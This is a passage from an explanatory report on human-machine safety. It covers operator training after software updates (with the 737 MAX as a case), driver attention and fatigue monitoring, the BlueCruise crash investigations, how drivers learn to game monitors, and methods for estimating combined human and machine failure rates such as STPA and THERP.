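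Then they swap. The person drills, and the robot places screws according to its predictions of what the person would do. Each time the person drills a screw, the software adds points to that action in that situation, then works out a new plan for the robot. The person can see what the robot predicts they would do and adjust.

In the experiment, 36 participants trained with a simulated robot and then worked with a real one. One group swapped roles with the robot, while the other always placed the screws and graded each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. The robot's initial plan always differed from how the participant preferred to work.

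| Result | Swapped roles | Graded the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's planned actions that matched the person's wishes | 96% | 75% |
| Trust in the robot to do the right thing at the right time (out of 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 seconds | 10.17 seconds |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 seconds | 9.22 seconds |

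The three timings come from the 20 participants who preferred to place the next screw while the robot was drilling. Those who had swapped roles waited 29 percent less than the comparison group. Nikolaidis and Shah report a 41 percent reduction, but 41 percent is how much longer the comparison group waited.

Cross-training made the work smoother, but swapping roles may not be the reason. When participants drilled, they showed the robot exactly what they wanted, which is more informative than a grade. A third group that demonstrated the drilling without the robot placing any screws would separate the two explanations. Cross-training also took slightly longer, though the researchers could not measure by how much.

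Higher trust does not necessarily make people safer either. Some people in the comparison group stood back while the robot moved. Those who trusted it more were better off only if their trust was justified, and the experiment did not test how people reacted when the robot failed.

*Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* later develops the same method, using a model of both the robot's own actions and the actions it predicts the person will prefer. PRODEC's simulations with fighter pilots also shape both the machine and the training.

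In a simulator, a driver could take the car's role and decide when to send a takeover request to someone watching a film. Drivers would learn how little time such a person has to take over. The manufacturer could also learn which warnings people consider fair, but should not simply adopt them, because a driver who dislikes interruptions may prefer warnings that come too late.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

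Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, whose MCAS flight-control software pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), a single false reading from the sensor that measures the wing's angle to the air could make MCAS do this repeatedly.

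Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. Indonesia's accident investigators listed this omission among the factors that contributed to the crash. The omission mattered when the software failed, though it would have made no difference in normal flight, because MCAS was meant to act only in rare conditions. Pilots had a procedure for a stabiliser that kept moving by itself, but MCAS stopped and started again, which made the fault harder to recognise.

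After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines written instructions for dealing with the fault, but these did not prevent the second crash. Nobody can know whether practice in a simulator would have saved the aircraft.

In April 2019, an FAA board reviewed Boeing's unfinished software fix for the 737 MAX and concluded that pilots would not need extra simulator training (Claims Journal, *FAA Board Sees No Need for New Boeing 737 Max Simulator Training*, 2019). The board's draft did require ground training on how MCAS works, how it can fail and how it alerts the crew (AVweb). By October 2020, the FAA had changed its position. *FAA Releases Proposed 737 MAX Training Requirements* (Aviation Week, 2020) describes a new draft with five scenarios in a full flight simulator, after a review of the relevant checklists. In one exercise, MCAS would activate as the aircraft approached or entered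 a stall, and each pilot would have to recover by hand (AIN, 2020).

The final requirements for airlines, which the FAA issued in November 2020, included:

- ground training and full-flight-simulator training before a pilot flew a MAX with the new software;
- simulators that ran the new software and reproduced the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, if pilots were to practise with it;
- additional topics in pilots' regular recurrent training;
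- extra ground and simulator training for pilots of the previous 737 generation, whose aircraft have similar warning, sensor and trim systems.

Boeing also revised eight checklists for abnormal situations, including those for unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabiliser.

The two FAA decisions concerned different stages of the fix, so the second does not prove that the first was wrong. But the 2019 review was too narrow. It covered only the training that the software changes called for, not whether pilots could already handle the kind of emergency that had caused the crashes.

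### When an update should trigger retraining

The MAX suggests a rule for software updates. The manufacturer should compare the operator's work before and after the update, when the machine fails as well as when it works. Operators need retraining before they use the new version if it changes any of the following:

- when the machine acts, stops acting or asks for help;
- what the operator sees, hears or feels;
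- what the operator has to do, or how quickly;
- how the machine can fail, including after a fault in one sensor.

A briefing is enough if the operator only has to know a fact and will have time to use it. Operators need practice if they must act within seconds, make sense of conflicting signals or break a habit. MCAS introduced a new automatic action and a new way for the aircraft to fail, and the crew had to respond quickly amid other warnings, so it called for practice. For the motorway car, the rule might work like this:

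| Update | What changes for the driver | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Faster route calculation | Nothing | None |
| The car can now drive through most roadworks | Fewer takeovers, so less practice | Briefing, and more frequent refreshers |
| The car now requests a takeover before tunnels | A new request where drivers have learned to relax | Briefing and a practice takeover |
| The driver must turn the wheel harder to override the car | An emergency action feels different | Practice |

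Whoever decides whether an operator needs retraining should compare the machine's current version with the one on which the operator last trained. Ten small updates may each seem too minor to require retraining but together produce a machine that the operator no longer understands.

Manufacturers have a financial reason to conclude that a new version requires no training, so they should test that conclusion. Operators who know only the old version could face the new version's failures in a simulator, with no briefing. If they do worse than they did with the old version, they need retraining.

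Even if all 20 crews in a test cope, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). A good result from a test this small therefore doesn't justify skipping the training where a mistake could kill people.

Operators may also need retraining when the machine has not changed. Pilots of the older 737s were flying the same aircraft as before, but the accidents showed that they needed to know more about it. A serious incident should therefore prompt the same review as an update does.

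Reactor operators can cover all of this in their regular requalification programme, which has to keep them informed of design changes. Car owners have no equivalent programme, so a manufacturer could keep a changed function switched off until the driver has completed a briefing and, where the rule requires it, a practice session in a simulator or on a closed track.

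## How can an operator's ability to perform be monitored?

Operator monitoring means measuring whether a person is attentive, fit and skilled enough for the assigned role. It is needed even after training, because a driver who could take over the motorway car in a practice session may not be awake on the road three months later. Attention can lapse within seconds, fatigue builds up over a shift and skill fades over months, so each needs its own measurements.

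| What can change | Timescale | What to measure | What the measurement should predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Seconds | Direction of the eyes and head | Whether the person would notice a hazard now |
| Fatigue and workload | Minutes to hours | Eyelid closure, heart activity, speed of response | Whether the person can still respond well later in the shift |
| Skill | Months | Accuracy by hand, results of unassisted work | Whether the person can do the task with the automation off |

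All of these measurements are indirect. A camera can record that a driver's eyes point at the road, but not whether the driver has noticed a lorry stopped there. A monitor must therefore measure its signal correctly, and that signal must also predict how well the person does the task.

### Attention over seconds

Driver monitoring usually relies on a camera. In the simulator described in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), an infrared camera behind the steering wheel takes 60 images a second. Software calculates which way the face and eyes point and how many millimetres apart the eyelids are.

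The software then has to turn these numbers into a judgement. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how Ford does this in BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. The software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell, and counts only the windscreen as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for 5 continuous seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to 10 km/h or a stop.

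Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which Europe's car-safety rating programme uses to score new cars, sets these thresholds:

| Driver's state | Sign |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Several looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds |
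| Unresponsive | No look at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for at least 6 seconds |

At 30 metres a second, a car covers 90 metres while its driver looks away for 3 seconds. If the driver then ignores the system's warning for another 3 seconds, the car will have travelled 180 metres by the time the system classes the driver as unresponsive. An emergency function can then bring the car to a safe stop, or slow it to below 10 km/h, while keeping its distance from the traffic ahead.

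A monitor that works well on average may still fail for some people. Naturally narrow eye openings, for instance, could look like drowsiness. To earn rating points, a system has to work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, and in both daylight and near-darkness. If dark sunglasses or a hat stop the system from working, it has to warn the driver within ten seconds. The manufacturer supplies the evidence and a laboratory spot-checks it, so the rating depends heavily on the manufacturer's own tests.

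These distraction thresholds suit a driver who has to watch the road. The driver of the motorway car may watch a film but may not sleep or climb into the back seat, so the car's monitor has to apply a different standard to the same camera images.

### Two fatal crashes with the monitor running

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect the emergency braking to respond in such conditions. Avoiding the crashes therefore depended on the drivers, and the monitor was supposed to keep them attentive.

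In the San Antonio, Texas, crash, which killed the driver of the stationary car, the Ford's driver was probably following directions on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he turned back to the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the system's 5-second timer, so the system recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although he had spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen.

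The Ford had already warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning he was about 270 metres away, with plenty of room to stop, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen. The monitor had detected his distraction, but the second warning did not hold his attention.

A rule that adds up short looks away from the road might have produced another warning. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit of 10. But this estimate includes all of the look that triggered the first warning, most of which came before the 30 seconds began. Without that part, the total is 10 to 13 seconds, at or just above the limit. The NTSB adds that a 2-second look at the road resets Euro NCAP's count, and the driver may have taken one between the two warnings.

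The other crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The Ford's driver had been drinking and was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. For the last five seconds before the crash, the monitor recorded her as looking through the windscreen. The one image it saved shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windscreen, because the camera sits on the steering column and cannot capture what is above the wheel. The system was also not designed to detect whether a driver is drowsy or drunk.

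Ford's monitor had done comparatively well in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. According to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of the 14 systems tested met all the monitoring requirements, but Ford's came very close. Ford's systems reacted at once when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, but they did not detect that the driver's hands were busy with something else, a weakness that probably mattered in Philadelphia.

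Researchers cannot tell from two crashes how often such monitors fail or how many crashes they have prevented. They would need records of ordinary journeys, including those on which a warning made the driver look up in time.

### Fatigue and workload over a shift

A driver can end a distraction by looking up but needs rest to recover from fatigue. Cameras estimate drowsiness mainly from the eyelids, for example from the share of time they are closed. Euro NCAP awards points to systems that detect drowsiness by the time a driver has passed level 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). At level 8, staying awake takes some effort.

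Such warnings tend to come late. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* points out that most methods depend on signs such as closing eyelids or a drooping head, which become prominent only after alertness has dropped markedly. Facial expression may help detect drowsiness earlier. *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* describes a Japanese system that looks for changes around the eyebrows, cheeks and mouth as well as the eyes.

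Automation also removes a useful sign of drowsiness, erratic steering. Ford has a separate feature that detects this, but according to the NTSB, it can work only while the driver is steering, so it cannot check the driver when BlueCruise is on.

Physiological sensors measure signals from the body rather than visible behaviour. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, an electrocardiogram records the heart's, and skin electrodes record changes in sweating. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) argues for using such signals alongside cameras, because stress, high workload and reduced readiness may have no distinctive outward sign.

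These sensors do very well in laboratories. *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection*, a systematic review, reports accuracy of up to 99.89 percent under controlled conditions for a method that tracks slow eye movements electrically. It also reports that visual methods can lose more than 40 percent of their performance in low light or when something covers part of the face.

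Laboratory results may not carry over to a car or a control room. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) calls EEG more accurate than the alternatives but impractical on the road for now, because it is intrusive and movement disturbs the signal. Drowsiness also has several causes, so software trained on people who missed a night's sleep may not recognise drowsiness in a well-rested driver on a dull road.

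Workload is harder to interpret, because an operator can work hard and still perform well. An air traffic controller with a racing heart may be handling a busy hour well, and a calm one may have overlooked two aircraft on converging paths. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, used physiological and behavioural data to classify operators' workload, and used the result to decide when software should help them. Adding behavioural data is sensible, because a rising heart rate is more worrying when the operator is also answering more slowly.

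Reaction tests come closer to measuring performance itself. *Tracking Vigilance While Driving* notes that research has consistently linked fatigue to longer reaction times and missed responses. Control room operators could therefore take a short test at the start and middle of a night shift. But the test would interrupt their work, and it might wake up a drowsy operator just long enough to pass.

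To validate a monitor for the motorway car, researchers could send unexpected takeover requests to drivers in a simulator after different amounts of sleep. If the drivers the monitor had flagged took over later or crashed more often than the others, its readings would help predict how well drivers respond to takeover requests. High agreement with experts who rate drowsiness from video would not be enough to validate the monitor.

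Aviation may come to depend on this kind of monitoring because aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests. Equipment would then have to detect whether the pilot on duty had become incapacitated. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, distinguish obvious incapacitation, such as a seizure, from subtle forms, such as a preoccupation with personal troubles. A subtly incapacitated pilot may move and speak normally and have normal vital signs.

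Simons and Maher (2025) conclude that sensors and algorithms for detecting incapacitation are either unavailable or not reliable enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. It listed incapacitation monitoring and drowsiness among the main areas for further work.

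### Why most warnings may be false

Like the detector for the edge of the motorway car's domain, an accurate driver monitor can still give mostly false warnings, because the dangerous state is rare. Suppose that software divides a journey into 10-second intervals, and that the driver is unsafe in 1 percent of them. The software detects 95 percent of the unsafe intervals (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 98 percent of the safe ones (its specificity). In 10,000 intervals, or about 28 hours of driving, it would do this:

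| | Unsafe intervals | Safe intervals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Warnings | 95 | 198 | 293 |

Only 95 of the 293 warnings, or 32 percent, are right. In general, if a share *u* of intervals is unsafe, the share of warnings that are right is

sensitivity × *u* ÷ [sensitivity × *u* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *u*)].

The driver in this example gets about seven false warnings an hour. If 0.1 percent of intervals were unsafe, fewer than one warning in 20 would be right. IIHS says too many false warnings can annoy drivers, and other research has linked annoyance to lower use of driver-assistance features.

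Designers can reduce false warnings by requiring two unsafe readings in a row. If errors in successive intervals were independent, the software would still detect about 90 percent of lasting problems, and 96 percent of its warnings would be right. But errors tend to repeat. If sunglasses make the eyes look closed to a camera in one interval, they will probably do so in the next. Waiting for a second reading also delays the warning by another 10 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels 300 metres.

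The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Roelen and colleagues cite a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. A monitor that raised one false alarm every 10,000 hours would produce more than 200 false alarms for every real incapacitation, but a pilot who flies 900 hours a year would get one only about every 11 years. An airline could easily accept that if the alarm only woke the resting pilot, but if it locked the pilot on duty out of the controls, the false alarms might be more dangerous than the incapacitations.

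### Skill over months

An employer can use records of everyday work, simulator checks or periodic spells of unassisted work to assess whether an operator has kept the skill to take over.

Airliners record their speed, height and control movements throughout a flight, and airlines can compare these with the intended path. When the autopilot is on, however, the data reflect how well the autopilot flies, so an analyst assessing the pilot has to pick out the parts flown by hand. The analyst also has to allow for the conditions, since a pilot who hand-flies only on calm days will look better than one who also does so in gusty wind.

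Suppose a pilot's accuracy on the approach worsens by one standard deviation of that pilot's own flight-to-flight variation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, the airline needs about 16 hand-flown approaches before the change and 16 after it. A short-haul pilot with 16 landings a month could provide them in two months by flying every approach by hand. A long-haul pilot with two or three landings a month would need about a year, so the airline has less data on the pilots who also get less practice.

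A simulator check gives every pilot the same weather and faults, but a single pass is weak evidence of ability. In the experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues, 26 percent of long-haul captains and 7 percent of short-haul first officers went outside the limits for a licence test. Suppose an examiner thinks a pilot is equally likely to fly like either group. After one pass, the probability that the pilot flies like the weaker group falls only from 50 to 44 percent. An examiner learns more by recording how far the pilot strayed than by recording only a pass or fail.

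Outcomes that either happen or don't, such as whether a doctor finds a growth, need far more cases. To detect a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂ with the same power and significance level, the number of cases needed in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in the Polish colonoscopy study, *n* is about 820.

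The 19 doctors in that study averaged 42 unassisted examinations each in the three months before the software was introduced. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years to reach 820 examinations, and almost five more for the second period. Three months of examinations would be too few to distinguish a real change from chance. Even if a doctor's true rate stayed at 28.4 percent, the measured rate would fall by six points or more about a quarter of the time.

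To get round this limit, a hospital can pool its doctors' results, which may reveal a decline in the department but not who is responsible. It can also test each doctor on recorded examinations known to contain a growth. About 110 recordings at each test would be enough to detect a fall in a doctor's detection rate from 80 to 63 percent, which is the same proportional loss. However, recordings test only whether the doctor can recognise a growth, not how well they move the camera to find one.

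Periodic unassisted work can also do harm if the automation is better than the person. For example, a doctor working without detection software may miss a growth that the software would have marked. Recorded cases and simulators avoid this risk, so they are better for routine checks. An employer can then use real unassisted work sparingly, to confirm that the test results carry over to the job.

### What should follow a bad reading

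The response should depend on how quickly the problem can get worse and how sure the monitor is.

| Reading | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | Warn the driver | Slow down and stop safely |
| Drowsiness | Warn the driver and suggest a place to rest | Stop, or bring in another operator |
| Overload | Delay minor requests | Pass some of the work to a colleague |
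| Poor result in a skill test | Test again, then give practice | Reassign the operator until they pass |
| Poor results from many operators | Review the training and the displays | Rely less on the operator |

A warning suits a distracted driver, who can look up at once, but it may keep a drowsy driver awake for only a few minutes. Switching off the automation would be worse, because it would leave all the driving to someone barely awake. Euro NCAP's protocol describes a safer response, in which the car's safety systems warn or intervene earlier to compensate for the driver's condition.

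An employer has more time to respond to a poor result on a skill test. Because a single result is unreliable, the employer should repeat the test before taking an operator off duty, unless the first result was dangerously bad. The operator should then practice the skills that were weak on the test.

When many operators do badly, the system should be redesigned, rather than the operators replaced or retrained one by one. If monitoring showed that one in 20 drivers of the motorway car was asleep when the car requested a takeover, the manufacturer would have to design for that. It could give earlier warnings, lower the maximum speed or restrict the car to roads where it can always stop safely by itself. Monitoring protects people only if the machine can do something safer than rely on an unfit operator.

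### Gaming and privacy

People adapt to monitors. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which 14 people drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. Autopilot measured attention only by the force the driver applied to the steering wheel. Over some 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

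Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26 percent, while the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before warnings escalated, but around the warnings they looked away more and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. A manufacturer that looked only at escalations might wrongly conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

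A camera check would have been harder to pass, but the driver in San Antonio passed one with glances of less than half a second, whether he meant to or not. Designers should therefore test a monitor on people who have used it for weeks, and compare its readings with an independent record of what those people were doing.

Constant monitoring also collects sensitive information. Pfister's plan for doctoral research, *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), warns that employers could misuse this information, and cites Amazon's tracking of its warehouse workers' performance. A heart sensor installed to detect fatigue could also reveal an illness, and a pilot might reasonably fear losing a licence as a result. Operators who expect punishment have a reason to defeat the sensor or hide their tiredness, which makes the monitoring less useful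 for safety.

The objections are weakest for a camera that processes images inside the vehicle and deletes them within seconds. Such a camera can prevent a crash without reporting the driver's inattention to anyone else. But investigators need some record. Ford's monitor kept only five seconds of data from before each crash, and the NTSB wants cars with such systems to record driver alerts and faults. A reasonable compromise would be to overwrite the data continuously and save the last minute or so only after a crash.

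Skill data need different rules because they are useful only if they are kept for months. An employer can let instructors use individual results to plan practice, while managers see only group totals. This also helps prevent managers from disciplining a doctor for three months of poor results, which are often due to bad luck.

Monitoring is easiest to justify when an operator's lapse could kill other people and somebody will act on the readings. Uber filmed its safety drivers, but its managers rarely watched the recordings, so the drivers lost some privacy without any added protection for Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by one of its test cars. The case for continuous heart or brain monitoring will remain weak until trials outside the laboratory show that it predicts poor performance better than a camera or a short reaction test.

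## How can the human and machine together be shown to be safe enough?

Even a fit, well-trained operator will sometimes miss a failure. To judge the whole system, an assessor needs to know how often the machine fails and nobody corrects it:

rate of uncorrected failures = machine's failure rate × chance that the operator misses a failure.

Suppose the motorway car fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its driver misses 1 percent of these failures. An uncorrected failure then happens once in a million hours. The manufacturer improves the software until it fails only once in 100,000 hours. Drivers now see fewer failures, get less practice and miss 20 percent of them. Uncorrected failures now happen twice in a million hours, so the system is twice as dangerous even though the software is more reliable. Because the software fails a tenth as often, the new system is safer than the old one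 only if drivers miss less than 10 percent of failures.

The 20 percent is an assumption, and there is little evidence on how far the miss rate rises. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that better driving software most likely makes safety drivers worse at stepping in, because they follow the situation less closely or trust the car more, but they did not measure this effect. The laboratory experiments on complacency are little help, because the software in them failed every few minutes, whereas a car owner might not see a failure for years.

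### Why multiplying two averages can mislead

The formula requires the chance that the operator misses a failure when one happens. An average miss rate from other conditions can be much too low if a machine failure and the operator's failure to correct it tend to occur together. The degree to which they do is called dependence.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. For the task of noticing a feature, they write the chance that both miss it as

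P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the person. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and negative if each is good at what the other finds hard.

Heavy spray could have this effect on the motorway car, because it obscures the road for the camera and the driver alike:

| | Clear weather | Heavy spray | All driving |
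|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Car's failures per 10,000 hours | 0.2 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Driver's miss rate | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Uncorrected failures per million hours | 0.1 | 45.1 | 4.6 |

The averages are the same as before, one failure in 10,000 hours and a 1 percent miss rate, but the machine fails and the driver misses it 4.6 times in a million hours instead of once. The driver's 1 percent is an average over all hours of driving, whereas 82 percent of the machine's failures happen in spray. Strigini and colleagues therefore recommend estimating failure rates separately for each class of case, which works only for the classes that an engineer has thought of.

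A single fault can also cause both failures. If the car does not detect that it has failed, it issues no takeover request, and a driver who is watching a film has no reason to look up. If 1 percent of the car's failures are silent in this way and drivers miss all of them, the overall rate doubles to about two in a million hours, even if drivers still miss only 1 percent of the rest. If 10 percent are silent, the rate rises to about 11 in a million hours.

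*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies the same reasoning to laboratory safety, with a researcher who spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70 percent. If their misses are independent, together they miss 6 percent of the hazards. But with the same two accuracy figures, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 20 percent, depending on how much their misses overlap.

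Software has the same problem. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions will fail at different times. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the assumption of independent failures has proved untenable.

### When a better machine does not make a safer system

Strigini and colleagues show that improving the machine alone can achieve little. In their example, which uses realistic but invented figures, 90 percent of cancers in ordinary screening are easy cases and 10 percent are difficult.

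| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the software has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the software has not | 18% | 90% |

Readers using the software miss 18.9 percent of all cancers. If the developer cuts the software's failures on easy cases by 90 percent, the readers' miss rate falls only to 18.7 percent, because they do almost as well on those cases when the software doesn't mark the cancer. The same improvement on difficult cases reduces the rate to 17.1 percent. Even with perfect software, readers would miss 16.6 percent, because they also miss some cancers that the software marks. To get below that, the hospital would have to change how the readers work.

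A better machine can even make the whole system worse. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate safety monitor that measured distances by laser and braked before a crash. They saved five versions of the network during its training and ran each on 2,400 trips, then replayed the trips with the monitor switched on. These are the results for two versions on the trips with twice the usual number of vehicles:

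| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later version crashed 26 percent less often by itself but 18 percent more often with the monitor, because a larger share of its remaining crashes were of kinds the monitor could not prevent.

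Measuring the two parts separately would have hidden this. Across all traffic conditions, an engineer who combined the later network's crash rate with the monitor's earlier success rate would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the simulated car had 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues call the idea that separate measurements solve the assessment problem "illusory".

Their car was so immature that it crashed every few kilometres. They present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. The monitor was a program, so it could not become bored or complacent, whereas a human supervisor may be less attentive and may also face harder failures.

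### Looking for failures before counting them

An engineer can measure the rate of a failure only after somebody has thought of it. Hazard analysis is the search for possible failures. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) presents Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from systems theory, whereas traditional methods start from the reliability of components.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) draws a system as a set of control loops, in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a way of choosing actions and a set of beliefs about the process, called a process model. The same diagram works whether the controller is a person or a computer. If the beliefs are wrong, the controller can cause an accident even though nothing has broken.

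Thomas (2018) gives the example of a car's gear lever that returns to the same position after every use. America's road-safety regulator found that it gave drivers poor feedback, so they could select a gear they did not intend and might get out believing the car was in park. Audi used a similar lever, but its software applies the parking brake if the driver leaves. An analyst who looked only at the lever would miss this difference in safety.

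To apply STPA, an analyst lists the accidents to prevent, draws the control loops and considers how each control action could be unsafe. A controller may fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time or stop too soon. The analyst then looks for beliefs that would make each unsafe action seem sensible. For the driver of the motorway car, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Unsafe action | Belief behind it | Possible remedy |
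|---|---|---|
| Does not take over before a tunnel | "The car drives through tunnels", as it did before an update | State the reason for the request |
| Brakes hard for a planned exit | "There is an obstacle ahead" | Use different sounds for routine and urgent requests |
| Finishes a text message first | "I have plenty of time" | Show a countdown |
| Steers briefly, then lets go | "The car is driving again" | Show clearly who is driving |

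Extensions to STPA give analysts more help with human behaviour. France (2017) developed one that examines why unsafe behaviour may seem appropriate at the time, and used it to compare four versions of an automated parking system. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied it to stall recovery in scenarios from Air France Flight 447. The approach suits this crash because the misleading stall warning gave the pilot reason to believe the correct action was wrong.

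*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) focuses on each point where information passes between person and machine. Its example is an imaginary air traffic system in which software recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. The recommendation could keep changing, or the controller could fail to understand it in time. The analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. A controller who repeatedly gets baffling recommendations may start to ignore them all, or accept them without understanding them. These two reactions need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them before the system is built.

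An analyst can use these methods to find dangerous designs early, and each scenario they find can become a test. But the methods give no probabilities, and no analyst can prove that the list of scenarios is complete. Detailed guidance is also patchy. University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* sets the objective of identifying hazards from interaction, especially handovers, and the training that people need. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.8 Human/machine interactions* covers the related task of finding how interaction could make a system depart from its required behaviour, but its practical guidance reads only "To be determined".

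### Putting a number on human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task. The analyst divides the task into steps, gives each step a probability of error, adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure and experience, and combines the results. Nuclear plants use such estimates in their risk assessments.

One of the most widely used methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), includes a correction for dependence between successive human actions. If *k* is the chance of failing the second action when the two are independent, then after a failure of the first it becomes

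*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*,

where *a* is the degree of dependence. The analyst chooses one of five levels. If each action has a basic error probability of one in 1,000, the choice has these effects:

| Dependence | *a* | Chance of failing the second action after failing the first | Both fail, per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Low | 1/20 | 5.1% | 51 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 14.4% | 144 |
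| High | 1/2 | 50% | 500 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

A change from zero to low dependence multiplies the answer by 51. But *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the values of *a* never had a documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

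Yang and Park made a first attempt at measuring them, with student operators who started up a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they list, *a* ranged from about 20 to 100 percent, always above THERP's moderate level. These estimates are very uncertain because each pair had at most 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. The list also includes no pair whose actions never failed together, which would have given an estimate of zero.

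The estimates also depend on *k*, which Yang and Park set at one in 1,000. For one pair of actions, students failed the second about a third of the time overall. Using that rate as *k* would lower the estimate of *a* from 53 to 30 percent. Yang and Park avoided the observed rates because they already include some dependence, so the true value of *a* may lie between these two estimates.

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The method's dependency model drops THERP's five levels. According to an NRC presentation, it distinguishes three ways one human failure can affect the next: through its consequences, through shared resources such as staff or time, and through people's thinking. The NRC was still seeking comments on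 the guidance until January 2026, according to its *Research Information Letter Report* (2025).

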